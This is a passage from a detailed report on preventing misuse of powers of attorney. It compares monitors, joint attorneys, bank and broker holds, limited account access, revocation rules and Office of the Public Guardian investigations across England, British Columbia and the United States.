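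If they must act together, the bank should refuse the transfer until Ruth agrees. This is the only private check described here that can stop a payment in advance. It works only if the bank enforces the rule and Ruth reads what she signs. It also doesn't cover money that Martin takes outside the power, for example with Joan's bank card or through a jointly owned account like the one a sibling in the Wyoming family allegedly hid.

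In New York, attorneys must act together unless the donor initials a statement that they may act separately. British Columbia also requires attorneys who share the same authority to act unanimously, unless the agreement says otherwise. These seem good defaults, since a donor who has not thought about the question gets the safer arrangement.

Joint action gives Martin a veto too. He could refuse to pay for a better care home because he wants to preserve his inheritance. In New York, either of them can ask a court to decide how they must act, but the care home might not wait for the decision. An English donor can reduce this risk by requiring both signatures only for some decisions, such as selling her house, and letting either attorney pay the bills alone.

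The death of one attorney can be worse than a deadlock because it can end the power. In England, this happens if the attorneys could act only jointly and the donor named no replacement. If they could act separately, the survivor carries on. In British Columbia, an agreement ends when an attorney dies unless it allows the others to continue or names an alternate who is willing and able to act. Anyone who chooses joint attorneys should also name a replacement.

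These are the answers to the five questions for each arrangement:

| Person | Knows of the role? | Sees the records? | Has time? | Independent of the attorney? | Can stop a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia monitor | Yes, completes a certificate | Yes, from the attorney | Must make reasonable efforts, usually unpaid | Not necessarily | No, but must report serious concerns |
| New York monitor | Only if someone tells them | Yes, from the attorney and banks | No duty to spend any | Not necessarily | No, but can go to court |
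| English person to notify | Yes, once the notice arrives | No | Three weeks to object | Not necessarily | No, but can object to registration |
| Attorney who must act jointly | Yes | Should see each transaction before agreeing | Has to consider every decision | Often a close relative | Yes |
| Attorney who may act separately | Yes | In New York, on written request | Can leave everything to the other | Often a close relative | No |

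### How often donors use these checks

No published figures seem to exist on how many donors in British Columbia or New York name a monitor, or on how often monitors discover abuse. British Columbia may not have an official total of representation agreements. The Act still defines a registrar, but the legislature repealed the provision for a registry before it came into force. The Public Guardian and Trustee could at least count the reports it receives from monitors and publish how many led to action.

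The English figures are better but discouraging. The Ministry of Justice reported that 83 per cent of lasting powers of attorney in 2017 named nobody to notify. An overwhelming majority of the solicitors it surveyed saw little value in naming anyone and did not recommend it.

The Ministry of Justice found only 47 applications to the Court of Protection in 2020 about objections to registration. It did not report how many came from people the donor had named. Even if all of them did, and 17 per cent of the year's roughly 920,000 new powers named someone, there would be only about one objection for every 3,300 powers that named someone. The number may be low because most powers are sound, because dishonest attorneys avoid donors who have named someone, or because the people who receive the notice don't know what to look for.

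People who did not have to be notified raised more concerns. In 2019/20 the OPG carried out 227 investigations after objections from outsiders, mostly about whether the donor had the capacity to make the power. It referred 115 of these objections to the court, and local authorities had made 48 of them. This suggests that useful warnings often come from people already involved in the donor's life, whether or not she named them.

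### Objections to naming someone

Some donors worry that a monitor will cause a family quarrel. Asking a daughter to check on her brother can look like an accusation, and if she resents him, she could use the role to harass him. A compulsory rule makes the request less insulting, because the donor can say that the law requires it. British Columbia also forbids monitors to disclose what they learn, except to carry out their duties or for an official investigation or court case, so the daughter may not pass her mother's bank statements around the family.

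The monitor's duty to tell the attorney about a suspicion gives an honest attorney a chance to explain a missing receipt before anyone reports him, but it also warns a dishonest one. A careful monitor should therefore collect the accounts before raising the concern. If the money is in immediate danger, anyone in British Columbia with reason to suspect abuse can object directly to the Public Guardian and Trustee.

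A donor who has nobody to name as monitor is harder to help, because a rule requiring a second person could leave her without any agreement. British Columbia partly solves this by letting her appoint an institution that needs no monitor. She can pay a professional to act as monitor only if the agreement sets the fee and the court approves it, even though the agreement is meant to keep her out of court.

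Monitors can also collude with the attorney. In British Columbia, a monitor must be at least 19 and willing and able to do the job, but need not be independent. The attorney's wife cannot witness the donor's signature, but those requirements don't bar her from monitoring her husband's use of the donor's money. The Public Guardian and Trustee can replace an unsuitable monitor, but only if someone notices the problem and asks, and the donor can no longer make a new agreement. The exemption for unanimous attorneys also leaves room for collusion, since a son and his wife could satisfy it.

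A friend may refuse to act as monitor for fear that the family will sue her if the attorney steals. In British Columbia, a monitor is not liable for the attorney's actions if she acts honestly and takes reasonable care, though one who never looks at the accounts could not count on this protection. New York imposes no fiduciary duty on monitors, which reduces the fear of being sued further but also gives them less reason to check the accounts. British Columbia's rule seems better for the donor, provided that it does not deter too many friends who would have monitored well.

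## Banks and brokers in the United States and Britain

A monitor usually learns of a theft after the money has gone, but a bank or broker receives the instruction beforehand and can refuse it. It can wrongly pay out for an attorney who is stealing, or wrongly refuse an honest one who needs to pay a mother's care home fees.

Precautions against theft by attorneys tend to block legitimate transactions too. A £20,000 transfer to the attorney's own account may be theft, or it may repay him for a bathroom he bought for the donor, and the clerk can't tell which from the screen.

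### Pressure to accept in the United States

The 2006 Uniform Power of Attorney Act mostly encourages banks to pay. Section 119 protects a bank that accepts a power in good faith if a notary appears to have acknowledged it. Unless the bank actually knows of a problem, it can treat the signature as genuine, the power as valid and the attorney as acting within his authority. The bank is treated as knowing only what the employee handling the transaction knows. If a daughter warns one branch about her brother and he then uses the power at another, where the clerk hasn't heard the warning, the bank can generally still rely on it.

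Section 120 penalises refusal. The broader of its two versions works like this:

1. Within seven business days of seeing an acknowledged power, the bank must accept it or ask for more. It can request the attorney's certificate of the facts under penalty of perjury, an English translation, or a lawyer's opinion on a legal question.
2. Once the bank has what it asked for, it has five business days to accept.
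3. It cannot insist that the donor sign the bank's own form instead.

If the bank refuses a power of attorney without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs of the case. States can choose a narrower version of this rule that covers only powers on the official form.

A bank that follows a thief's instruction in good faith will therefore usually owe the donor nothing, while a bank that wrongly refuses an honest attorney may have to pay the attorney's legal fees. The threat of having to pay those fees is weaker in practice, because few people will sue over one unpaid bill.

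The Act does let a bank refuse a power of attorney if it believes in good faith that the power is invalid or that the attorney lacks authority for the transaction. The bank may also refuse if it has told adult protective services that the attorney may be abusing the donor, or knows that someone else has. A clerk's suspicion isn't enough for this second exception unless someone has reported it. That seems sensible, because the agency can demand the attorney's records and the clerk can't. The exception doesn't require the bank to refuse, so it can still pay after a report has been made.

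New York tightened its own rules in June 2021. A bank has ten business days to accept a power on the state's form, reject it in writing with reasons, or ask for a sworn statement. If the donor or attorney responds to the reasons, the bank has seven more business days to make a final decision. A court can then order it to accept the power and, if the refusal was unreasonable, award damages as well as legal costs. Damages matter to a family that has lost a house sale while the bank was deciding. As under the Uniform Act, a report to adult protective services is a valid reason to refuse.

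### Temporary holds by brokers

American brokers have a third option, which is to delay a transaction. In February 2018, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees them, introduced Rule 2165. The rule lets a firm temporarily hold a payment out of the account of a customer aged 65 or over. It also covers younger adults if the firm reasonably believes that an impairment prevents them from protecting their interests. Since 2022, firms have also been able to hold sales and purchases of securities.

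1. The firm must reasonably believe that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so, or has tried or will try to. The rule's definition of exploitation expressly includes the use of a power of attorney.
2. Within two business days it must notify everyone authorised to deal with the account, and the customer's trusted contact if there is one. It can leave out anyone it suspects.
3. It must start an internal review immediately. The hold can last up to 15 business days.
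4. If the review supports the suspicion, the firm can add up to 10 business days.
5. If the firm has also reported the matter to a state regulator, another state agency or a court, it can add 30 more. The total is 55 business days, or eleven weeks, though a court or state agency can end the hold sooner or extend it.

Suppose Martin, who is attorney for his mother, Joan, tells her broker to sell $90,000 of her shares and send him the proceeds. The broker can put the sale on hold and tell Joan and her trusted contact, Ruth, without warning Martin. The hold need only cover the suspicious transaction, so the monthly payment to Joan's care home can still go through. A hold is therefore much less drastic than freezing the account or refusing to deal with Martin at all.

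The rule permits holds but does not require them, so a firm that ignores an obvious theft does not break it. It protects a firm that places a hold from discipline under certain FINRA rules, but not from a lawsuit by an honest attorney whose sale fell through. The rule doesn't cover ordinary banks. Some states have passed laws letting banks delay payments, so Martin's chances of emptying the current account depend partly on where Joan lives.

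There seems to be no published national count of holds, or of how many stopped a real theft. FINRA added the last 30 days after firms complained that outside investigations often took longer than the original limit of 25, which suggests that firms were using the rule but gives little indication of how much money it saved. In *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (2020), the economists Carlin, Umar and Yi compared reports of suspected exploitation in states before and after those states passed laws enlisting financial firms against it. Reports fell by a few per cent. That is encouraging, but the fall could also come from changes in what firms chose to report, and the study covered exploitation by anyone, not only by attorneys.

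### Trusted contacts and reports

FINRA's Rule 4512 requires a broker to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, an adult whom the broker may call about the customer. The broker asks when it opens the account or, for an older account, when it next routinely updates the customer's details. The customer can decline and still have the account.

The firm may speak to the trusted contact about possible exploitation. It may also ask about the customer's health and current address, and whether anyone holds a power of attorney. The contact cannot trade, withdraw money or demand statements, and so has much less access than a New York monitor. But the contact doesn't have to watch the account for signs of exploitation, because the firm will call if it notices any.

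A donor should choose someone other than her attorney as her contact, because a firm that suspects the attorney can avoid calling that person but may then have nobody else to call.

Firms that suspect abuse have also worried that reporting it could breach the customer's privacy. In fewer than a third of the suspicious activity reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sampled, the firm stated that it had also told another authority, such as adult protective services. Those reports predate the Senior Safe Act of May 2018, which gives banks, brokers, investment advisers and insurers immunity from liability for disclosing suspected exploitation of someone aged 65 or over to specified agencies. The immunity applies only if the firm has trained its relevant staff and the employee reports in good faith and with reasonable care. New employees in these roles must be trained within a year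 of starting.

The Senior Safe Act's immunity covers disclosing suspected abuse but not refusing to pay, and the Act doesn't require anyone to report. A firm can therefore report an agent under the Act and still pay him the customer's money the next day.

### How British banks deal with attorneys

After the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) has registered a lasting power, the attorney must also register it with each bank. The bank checks his identity, whether he can act alone and whether the donor has restricted his authority. It then adds him to the account and decides what kind of card or log-in to give him.

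Attorneys have complained about this second registration for years. *Power of attorney blocked by major banks* (Nemeth, 2018) reported a poll by the consumer organisation Which? of about 2,900 members who had used powers of attorney. One in five said banks were particularly difficult to deal with when registering a power, compared with 9 per cent for private pension providers and the government's pensions department. Post Office Money, Tesco Bank and Virgin Money refused attorneys online access, although an attorney is entitled to the same access as the donor. Staff at HSBC and TSB told callers, wrongly, that they had to register in person.

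Those banks may well have improved since, but complaints have continued. Which? says its investigations have found delays in registration and attorneys who couldn't get the best savings rates. A donor with £60,000 who earns one percentage point less interest loses £600 a year, even though nobody has stolen anything. MoneyAge's *FCA calls on banks and societies to improve power of attorney policies* reports a more serious problem. The Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, found that unclear procedures had left some customers and their representatives unable to get at money for essential bills.

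In December 2025 the Office of the Public Guardian and the UK Regulators' Network reissued their advice to firms, *Supporting customers who may not be able to make their own decisions*. They acknowledge in it that attorneys often find dealing with service providers confusing. The first edition came out in 2019, so guidance alone has evidently not solved the problem.

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that a bank must make enquiries before paying if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone acting for the customer is trying to defraud her. This is a stricter test than section 119, under which an American bank loses its protection only if it acts in bad faith or actually knows of the problem. Neither test helps the donor much if the payments look ordinary, as they may when an attorney steals £1,500 a month and labels it "care".

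Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment until the fourth business day after receiving the order if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. Parliament made this rule mainly to combat scams. The delay may give a bank enough time to ask the donor whether she really agreed to a purchase, such as cryptocurrency from a stranger, but it leaves little time to get an attorney's accounts, particularly if the donor can't say what they should contain.

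### People who help without authority

Many people who manage a relative's money never register anything. Devon Fields Consulting's *Hidden Heroes* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 849 British adults who had helped someone with banking or money in the previous year. LINK, the cash machine network, paid for the research. The sample was not nationally representative, and many of those receiving help were capable people who disliked banking apps.

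Fifty-four per cent of the helpers had no formal authority. Nineteen per cent had a lasting power of attorney, and smaller numbers had other arrangements, such as a linked payment card. Twenty-six per cent said the person they helped shared passwords or security codes with them, 17 per cent logged in for that person on their own device, and 13 per cent used that person's card reader or security key.

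Only 19 per cent of the helpers without authority (87 out of 456) said they shared passwords, compared with about 34 per cent of everyone else, a group made up mostly of people who had authority and a few who weren't sure. Devon Fields Consulting also found that people with a lasting power were more likely to have the other person's passwords. They may do more of the banking, but several asked for a proper log-in of their own, so poor access for attorneys is probably part of the reason.

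Nationwide's *Banking still out of reach for many people with a learning disability* (2025) reports that 87 per cent of adults with a learning disability also risk financial harm through informal workarounds. These include relatives pretending to be the customer on the telephone, according to Finextra's *Project Nemo demands better banking for adults with a disability*. In *If I Needed Someone*, a report for the charity Money and Mental Health, Lees (2025) found that 22 per cent of people with mental health problems had shared a PIN or log-in.

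Lees also asked the charity's panel of people with mental health problems how they had given someone else access to an account. Only 14 per cent had used a power of attorney, although 86 per cent of the panel had heard of them. An unauthorised route, such as handing over a card, had been used by 65 per cent. Some people Lees heard from felt that a formal power gave away too much control. People whose condition comes and goes have good reason to feel this, since they may need help only some of the time.

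### Why a shared password hides who acted

A bank identifies a customer by her password, her device and sometimes a code sent to her phone. If Martin logs in with Joan's password and sends himself £1,500, the bank records that Joan made the payment. If he had his own log-in as her attorney, the record would show that he made it.

An investigator who finds the payment a year later has to work out who made it. The bank may have kept details of the device used or its location, but these prove little if Martin lives with his mother and uses her tablet. He can say she made the payment herself or asked him to, and if she has dementia, she may not be able to contradict him.

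The missing record also hurts honest helpers. One woman in the survey worried that the person she helped would tell other people the PIN and that she would get the blame. Sixty-two per cent of the helpers were the only person helping, so many would have no other witness to what they did.

A shared password also bypasses safeguards the donor may have chosen. If Joan's lasting power requires Martin and Ruth to act together, the bank should ask for both of them, but it won't ask Ruth about a payment that Joan appears to have made, or apply any restrictions in the power. Martin can use the password even if there is no power or the OPG has refused to register one.

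Advising families to stop sharing passwords is therefore reasonable, but an attorney who can't get a log-in still needs a way to pay the gas bill. Branch closures add to the problem, because a cashier can notice a son answering his mother's questions for her, while an app only checks that the code is correct. Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services*, a 2026 report for the British government, points out that informal help from relatives and carers hides how many customers can't use digital or telephone banking. It recommends requiring the larger banks to provide reasonable access to in-person services, which could help some donors do their own banking for longer.

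### What UK Finance has proposed

On 5 November 2026 UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, announced initiatives to improve banking for people who face barriers to managing their money, including those with limited or fluctuating mental capacity. In *Mental capacity and financial independence*, an article for financial advisers, the lawyer Bolwig (2026) thinks the proposals raise the question of how advisers can support clients' independence while protecting them from exploitation.

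UK Finance already had a working group on third-party access and mental capacity. *Briefing Note on Support with Decision-Making* reports that the group's chair met Pearl. In an earlier statement to The Independent, UK Finance listed three tools that banks had developed: third-party access, spending alerts sent to a trusted person, and limited-use cards for carers. It also said that sharing access safely was legally complex and that a clear legislative framework would help.

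The UK government's *Mental Capacity small payments scheme* restates the principle that an adult needs proper legal authority to deal with another adult's property. A third-party mandate lets someone else run a customer's account at one bank, but she can set one up only while she has capacity, as Which?'s *Banking with dementia* explains. Unlike a durable power, a mandate also ends if she loses capacity, so an alert or carer's card that depends on it could stop working at the same time.

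Legal complexity doesn't fully explain why the tools are so scarce. Several of the largest banks signed industry principles on third-party access, and most of the signatories aimed to put them fully into practice by May 2018, according to UK Finance. In October 2025, Money and Mental Health's *Forced to share PINs, left open to fraud!* found that three of 18 providers would send notifications to a third party and one offered partial access with payment limits. The banks had not necessarily promised those features, but three providers had found a lawful way to send notifications, so the others presumably could have too.

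UK Finance can't force a bank to adopt its ideas. Another count of those 18 providers in a year or two would be a fair test of the November announcement.

### Giving a helper less than full access

Banks could reduce both of their mistakes by offering something between full access and none. Lees (2025), in *All together now*, calls powers of attorney "too blunt" for many people and wants every bank to offer carers' cards, notifications and payment controls. These are the main kinds of limited permission, with invented amounts:

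| Permission | What an honest helper can do | What a dishonest one could still take |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Spot scams and missed bills | Nothing directly |
| Card with a £200 weekly limit | Buy food and pay small bills | £10,400 a year |
| Second approval above £1,000 | Pay routine bills alone | Any number of payments of £1,000 or less |
| Full access | Everything the donor could do | Everything in the account |

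View-only access may be the most useful of these for a relative who is not the attorney. Ruth could see £1,500 leaving her mother's account each month but couldn't withdraw money herself, and she wouldn't need grounds for suspicion or a lawyer. The donor gives up some privacy, and Ruth would still see only the accounts she knows about.

A spending limit caps the loss without anyone having to decide whether a purchase is honest. It works best early in the donor's decline, when she needs help with shopping but can still manage her savings. Paying a care home £1,200 a week would require a separate arrangement, such as a standing payment to that home alone.

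A second-approval rule needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. Otherwise Martin could send himself £999 every day and take nearly £30,000 in a month. Joan can be the second approver while she has capacity, but after that it must be another attorney or someone else with authority. The approver also needs a separate log-in that Martin can't use, because if he knows Joan's password he can approve his own payments.

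It also matters who sets the limits. Which? rightly criticised banks for restricting attorneys' access in 2018, because the donors had granted full authority. A limit that the donor chose while she had capacity respects her decision. The bank would need some way to change it later, since a sensible weekly limit for a woman living at home could be too low once she needs full-time care.

Money Carer's *The Financial Services Gap for Powers of Attorney* recommends adjustable permissions, approval by two people for large payments, real-time monitoring and a digital record of who did what. It also recommends letting attorneys register once for all banks. Its criticism of all-or-nothing access matches Lees's independent findings. But Money Carer is preparing to launch a banking platform with these features, which it wants to sell to banks, and its announcement gives no trial results. The paper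 is therefore a vendor's proposal and doesn't show that the features reduce theft.

In June 2026 a coalition led by the Centre for Finance, Innovation and Technology began designing "Supported Payments", in which the customer makes everyday payments herself with a trusted person involved (CFIT, 2026). The Treasury backs the project. The first users are meant to be adults with a learning disability, though IT Brief UK's *CFIT launches coalition on supported payments for inclusion* (2026) reports that it could later suit people with dementia. Because the customer would pay while the helper watched, the helper would have far less opportunity to steal than an attorney, who makes the payments himself, often with nobody watching. A donor with advanced dementia can't make the payments, so she would still need an attorney.

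## Revoking a power that others still rely on

Once a bank has added an attorney to an account, it will usually keep accepting his instructions until somebody tells it to stop. The donor can revoke his authority by signing a document, but the law protects a bank that pays him without knowing she has revoked it. How much a revocation protects her therefore depends largely on whom she tells and how soon.

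### Who can revoke a power

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the donor of an English lasting power can revoke it at any time while she has the capacity to do so. The official guide *When a lasting power of attorney ends* asks her to send the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) the original power and a deed of revocation, a short witnessed statement. The lawyer Stretton-Hill, in *Change your mind, change your power*, says a deed isn't strictly necessary, because the donor can also revoke the power by giving the attorney notice or by her conduct. He still recommends a deed because it makes her intention clear.

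A registered enduring power is harder to revoke, because the attorney registered it on the ground that the donor was losing capacity. According to another official guide, *Use or cancel an enduring power of attorney*, she must apply to the Court of Protection, pay £432 and wait up to 16 weeks for a decision. She may also have to prove her capacity. Her revocation has no effect until the court confirms it. Until then, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, her bank does not count as knowing of a revocation even if she warned it on the day she applied, so it could keep paying the attorney for nearly four months.

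Capacity can be in dispute with a lasting power too. 39 Essex Chambers describe the case of a woman with bipolar disorder who appointed her daughters as attorneys, apparently to protect her money during manic episodes. Eighteen months later she signed a deed revoking the power. The solicitor who was present thought she had capacity, but a psychiatrist instructed months afterwards disagreed. The judge held that she had to understand:

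- who her attorneys were and what authority they had;
- why she had appointed them;
- why it was necessary or expedient to revoke the power;
- the foreseeable consequences of revoking it.

The judge found, on a fine balance, that she had not had capacity, so her deed failed. The court then revoked the power itself and appointed a deputy, because the daughters' refusal to follow her current wishes was causing harm. This was awkward because she had appointed them to refuse such wishes. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers also question the reasoning. They think the court should have asked whether the daughters' behaviour was against her best interests, not whether revocation was in her best interests.

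If the donor lacks capacity, a court needs grounds to revoke the power, such as fraud, undue pressure or an attorney who acts against her best interests. Stretton-Hill explains that the donor's intention to replace her attorney is not enough if she lost capacity before doing so, although the court can decide whether her conduct had already revoked the power.

Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1511*, by contrast, an attorney must obey a revocation even if he believes the donor lacks capacity, unless she is under a court guardianship. She can hand him the revocation or send a signed and dated one to his last known address. A son who is abusing the power therefore can't ignore his mother's letter by claiming that she is confused. The rule also binds a son who suspects that a new boyfriend dictated the letter, and he may then have to seek guardianship to protect her.

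### Old powers and stray copies

Under section 110 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a new power of attorney cancels an earlier one only if it expressly revokes that power or all others. Michigan has had the same rule since July 2024 (Michigan Legislature, *MCL 556.210*, 2023). The commissioners who drafted the Uniform Act wanted to prevent accidental revocations. For example, a donor whose daughter manages everything may later authorise someone else to sign the papers for one house in a distant city, without wanting to end her daughter's authority.

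English law seems readier to infer a revocation. Stretton-Hill thinks that making a new lasting power "fairly clearly" indicates an intention to revoke the previous one, but he advises donors to state the revocation in the new document and specify when the old power ends. If the old power ends when a donor signs the new one, she has no attorney for the nine weeks or so until the OPG registers it. If the old power ends on registration, an attorney she no longer trusts keeps his access during those weeks.

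A new power can also be valid even if the revocation of the old one fails. In *Re Cloutt (2008) COP 7/11/08*, reported by Mental Health Law Online, a donor with a registered enduring power signed a lasting power appointing a different attorney and a deed revoking the enduring power. A doctor had certified that the donor had the capacity to make the new power. When the new attorney asked the court to confirm the revocation, the judge wanted more evidence, because someone with the capacity to make a new power may not have the capacity to revoke an old one.

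Copies of a power of attorney can remain in circulation even after a clear revocation. Under the Uniform Act, a photocopy or emailed copy generally has the same effect as the original. In England, lawyers can certify copies and the OPG sells official ones, according to the Law Society's *LPA practice note* (2022). When the OPG cancels a registration, the original and any official copies must go back to it, as Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 sch 1 pt 3* sets out. That rule does not mention lawyer-certified copies. An attorney who says he has lost a document need only explain in writing when and how he lost it, or when he last had it.

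Recovering every copy of the power of attorney would not be enough to stop an attorney who already has a bank card or log-in, because he can use the account without showing anyone the document.

### How the law protects people who do not know

Under section 5 of England's *Powers of Attorney Act 1971*, an attorney who does not know that the donor has revoked the power incurs no liability because of the revocation. If someone else deals with the attorney without knowing of the revocation, the transaction is as valid in that person's favour as if the power still existed. Anyone who knows of an event that ends the power, such as the donor's death, is treated as knowing of the revocation.

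Section 14 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives similar protection when the OPG has registered a lasting power that was never valid, such as KA's powers, which failed because the certificate provider had asked her only one question. The protection applies even after the OPG cancels the registration, so a bank that hasn't heard about the cancellation can still rely on the power.

In the United States, section 110 of the Uniform Act protects both the attorney and anyone else who acts in good faith without actual knowledge that the authority has ended. For notarised powers, the test under section 119 is again only what the employee handling the transaction knows.

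The English rule can also prevent a donor from recovering a house sold under a revoked power. Suppose the attorney sells the house to a buyer who then resells it to someone acting in good faith. If the first sale was completed within twelve months of the power coming into operation, the law conclusively presumes, in the second buyer's favour, that the first buyer did not know of the revocation. The donor can't recover the house from the second buyer by proving that the first buyer knew.

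These rules shift the risk to the donor so that other people will accept powers of attorney. In the survey that informed the Uniform Act, 63 per cent of respondents reported occasional difficulty with acceptance and another 17 per cent reported frequent difficulty. If banks also had to bear the loss from every revocation they hadn't heard about, they would have to contact the donor before each payment or refuse to deal with attorneys. Contacting the donor would be useless if she had lost capacity, which is when she most needs the power to work.

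A donor with capacity is also well placed to prevent the loss, because she knows she has revoked the power and probably knows where she banks. This argument is much weaker if the donor has since lost capacity. It is also weaker if the bank could have checked an official register online, which nobody could do when Parliament passed the 1971 Act. Parliament could limit the protection to banks that had recently checked the register, though it would need an exception for powers that banks can't check online.

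### A withdrawal on day 10

Suppose Joan has capacity and revokes the power held by her son Martin:

- **Day 0:** Joan signs the revocation.
- **Day 3:** Martin learns of it.
- **Day 5:** Her first bank receives a letter about it. She never tells her second bank.
- **Day 10:** Martin withdraws £20,000 from the second bank and keeps it.

In both countries, the second bank can rely on the power if it acted in good faith and didn't know of the revocation. Joan therefore bears the loss unless Martin repays her. Martin isn't protected, because he had known of the revocation for a week.

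In England, she would claim the £20,000 from Martin under the general law, since section 5 protects people who don't know of a revocation and does not create a separate remedy. Under section 117 of the Uniform Act, he must restore her property to the value it would have had if he had not broken his duties. This could include lost interest as well as the £20,000. If he used her money to pay his own lawyer, he must repay that too. Section 117 does not mention her legal costs, though other law may let her claim them.

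The result would change if Martin had gone to the first bank. The table gives the person who would bear the loss if he couldn't repay it:

| Withdrawal | England | Uniform Act | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank, day 4 | Joan | Joan | Joan |
| First bank, day 10 | Probably the bank | The bank if the employee handling the withdrawal knew, otherwise Joan | The bank if it had had a reasonable opportunity to act on the letter |
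| Second bank, day 10 | Joan | Joan | Joan |

New York's rule on written notice is better for Joan than the Uniform Act's. A bank there counts as having notice once it has received her letter at the office where the account is located and had a reasonable opportunity to act on it, so she doesn't have to show that a particular cashier had read it.

If Martin had made the withdrawal on day 2, he would not have been liable for using a revoked power, provided he acted in good faith. But if he kept the £20,000 for himself, he would probably still be liable, because a power that was still in force would not have entitled him to take it.

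An agent might lie about when he learned that his power had been revoked. New York law treats him as having received a posted revocation within a reasonable time, even if he never opens the envelope. In England, his actual knowledge matters, so the person revoking the power should keep proof of delivery or tell him in front of a witness.

### Getting the news to everyone

Writing to every bank, broker and pension provider is the most useful step, because an institution that has been told of the revocation can't later claim it didn't know. But an English donor could follow the official instructions exactly and still miss this step. The *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007) require her to notify the OPG and the attorneys, and the official guide to ending a lasting power doesn't mention banks. The guide to enduring powers does tell a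 donor who cancels an unregistered one to notify her banks, and the OPG could add the same sentence to the guide for lasting powers.

The order of notice also matters. In the example, Martin knew two days before the first bank did, which gave him time to empty that account too. Joan would have done better to tell both banks on day 0, before telling him, and to ask each to confirm that it had cancelled his card and log-in. Some donors don't want to tell the attorney at all, for fear of his anger. That is risky because an attorney who doesn't know about the revocation keeps his legal protection. He will also find out anyway when the OPG tells him it has cancelled the registration.

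Joan's letters won't cover an account that she has forgotten or that Martin opened without telling her. She can look for it in old statements and tax papers, and ask Martin for his records. But his records may arrive too late to help on day 10, and he may leave out the account she is looking for.

Recording a revocation works best for land. If someone has recorded a New York power in the land records, the donor must record the revocation in the same office, where a careful buyer should find it. A bank clerk handling a withdrawal has little reason to look there. England's register also covers powers over bank accounts, but removing a power from it does not by itself notify a bank that checked the register a year earlier.

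Live checking solves more of the problem, but only if the bank checks again before it pays. A bank that checks the register only when it first adds the attorney can miss a later revocation, just as it could with a paper copy. Many older lasting powers are also missing from Use an LPA, the OPG's online service. *Government has ‘no plans’ to update online service*, in Today's Wills and Probate, reports that a minister said these powers are on a previous computer system and could not be added "without significant manual intervention".

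These methods work less well for a donor who has lost capacity, because she can't revoke the power, write the letters or remember where she had savings. If the court revokes the power for her after an investigation, a deputy may have to reconstruct her finances from whatever post and statements remain, while the former attorney knows where every account is.

If banks registered their interest in a power with the OPG when they accepted it, the OPG could automatically tell them when it ended. The donor would not need to know which banks had accepted it, and the deputy would start with a list of them. The OPG could not alert a bank that had accepted a photocopy without registering, and it could alert the others only after somebody had told it that the power had ended.

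## Investigation, prosecution and recovery of the money

Cancelling a power of attorney can stop further withdrawals, but it doesn't recover money already taken. Someone has to discover the theft, prove it and get a court order against the attorney, who must still be able to pay. In England, the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) can investigate an attorney, the Court of Protection can remove him, and the police and prosecutors can pursue criminal charges. Recovering the money usually takes a separate civil claim by the donor, by a deputy acting for her or, after her death, by her executor.

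### How thefts come to light

*Preventing Power of Attorney Abuse* (Craft, 2014), an article for Alabama lawyers, describes the case of Virginia Freck, a childless widow with signs of dementia. In 2006 she signed a form appointing Joe, her late husband's great-nephew, as her attorney. Joe's girlfriend had drafted the form. He took more than $2.5 million in all, spending $53,000 a month on casinos, alcohol, motorcycles, a house for himself, a convenience store and a bulldozer. The abuse came to light only when one of Freck's accounts was overdrawn and she was in danger of losing her apartment.

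Victims who know about a theft may still say nothing. A mother may be ashamed, or may depend on the son who is taking her money and not want him to go to prison. In *How Do Abused Elderly Persons and Their Adult Protective Services Caseworkers View Law Enforcement Involvement*, Jackson and Hafemeister (2013) interviewed American victims of elder abuse and their caseworkers, and found that the victims were generally not receptive to the criminal justice system.

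A donor with capacity is entitled to protect a son who is misusing her money, though she may be doing so out of fear. The OPG cannot investigate while she has capacity, so anyone worried about her has to try the police or the local council. A daughter who suspects her brother but cannot see the bank records may have nothing to report except signs such as an unpaid bill or his new car.

### What an OPG investigation can do

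If the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) finds evidence of a crime during an investigation, it can refer the case to the police. The OPG cannot itself recover money or property, bring criminal charges or impose penalties, according to its *Investigations at OPG* (2026). Its power to investigate ends when the donor dies, the power of attorney ends or the attorney gives up the role.

That last limit gives a dishonest attorney a reason to resign. When the OPG has concerns that could lead it to ask the court to remove an attorney, it explains them to him and tells him he can step down. His resignation protects the donor from further misuse of the power and saves the cost of a court case. But it can mean that nobody examines what he did before he resigned, and a later claim for the money would need evidence of that.

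The Office of the Public Guardian closed 2,982 investigations in 2025/26, including some into deputies:

- 13 per cent, or about 390, led to action in the Court of Protection.
- 5 per cent, or about 150, ended in an alternative to court action, such as revised accounts.
- 82 per cent, or about 2,450, needed no further action.

The 82 per cent includes unfounded concerns, problems that the investigation put right, and cases the OPG had to drop, for example because the donor had died. It could therefore include attorneys who misused the donor's money as well as innocent ones. The OPG's published results do not show how many cases were of each kind.

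The average investigation took 198 working days, or more than nine months, compared with 138 the year before and a target of 70. Once the OPG's lawyers had accepted that a case needed court action, they took another 38 working days on average to file the application. At the end of March 2026, 3,224 investigations were still open, more than the office had closed all year. It has hired more investigators, but they will take time to train.

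The delay can be expensive because only the court can restrict an attorney's authority. An attorney who is taking £1,500 a month could take another £14,000 during an investigation of average length if nobody asks the court to intervene. The OPG assesses urgent risks much faster, and reviewed 97 per cent of possible safeguarding concerns within two working days. But it does not usually update the person who raised the concern unless they have a professional safeguarding role. A daughter who raises a concern may therefore wait most of a year without knowing whether she should pay a lawyer.

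If the donor dies during an investigation, the OPG will not finish it, so her executor has to go to the police or sue the attorney.

### Why police and prosecutors turn cases down

American police have often told victims that misuse of a power of attorney is a civil matter. Nerenberg (1999) reported that officers said this even when the attorney's conduct was also a crime, and that they advised victims to find a lawyer and sue. Craft described the same problem fifteen years later. The advice makes some sense, because a civil court requires less proof and can order repayment, but a donor whose attorney has emptied her accounts may not be able to pay a lawyer.

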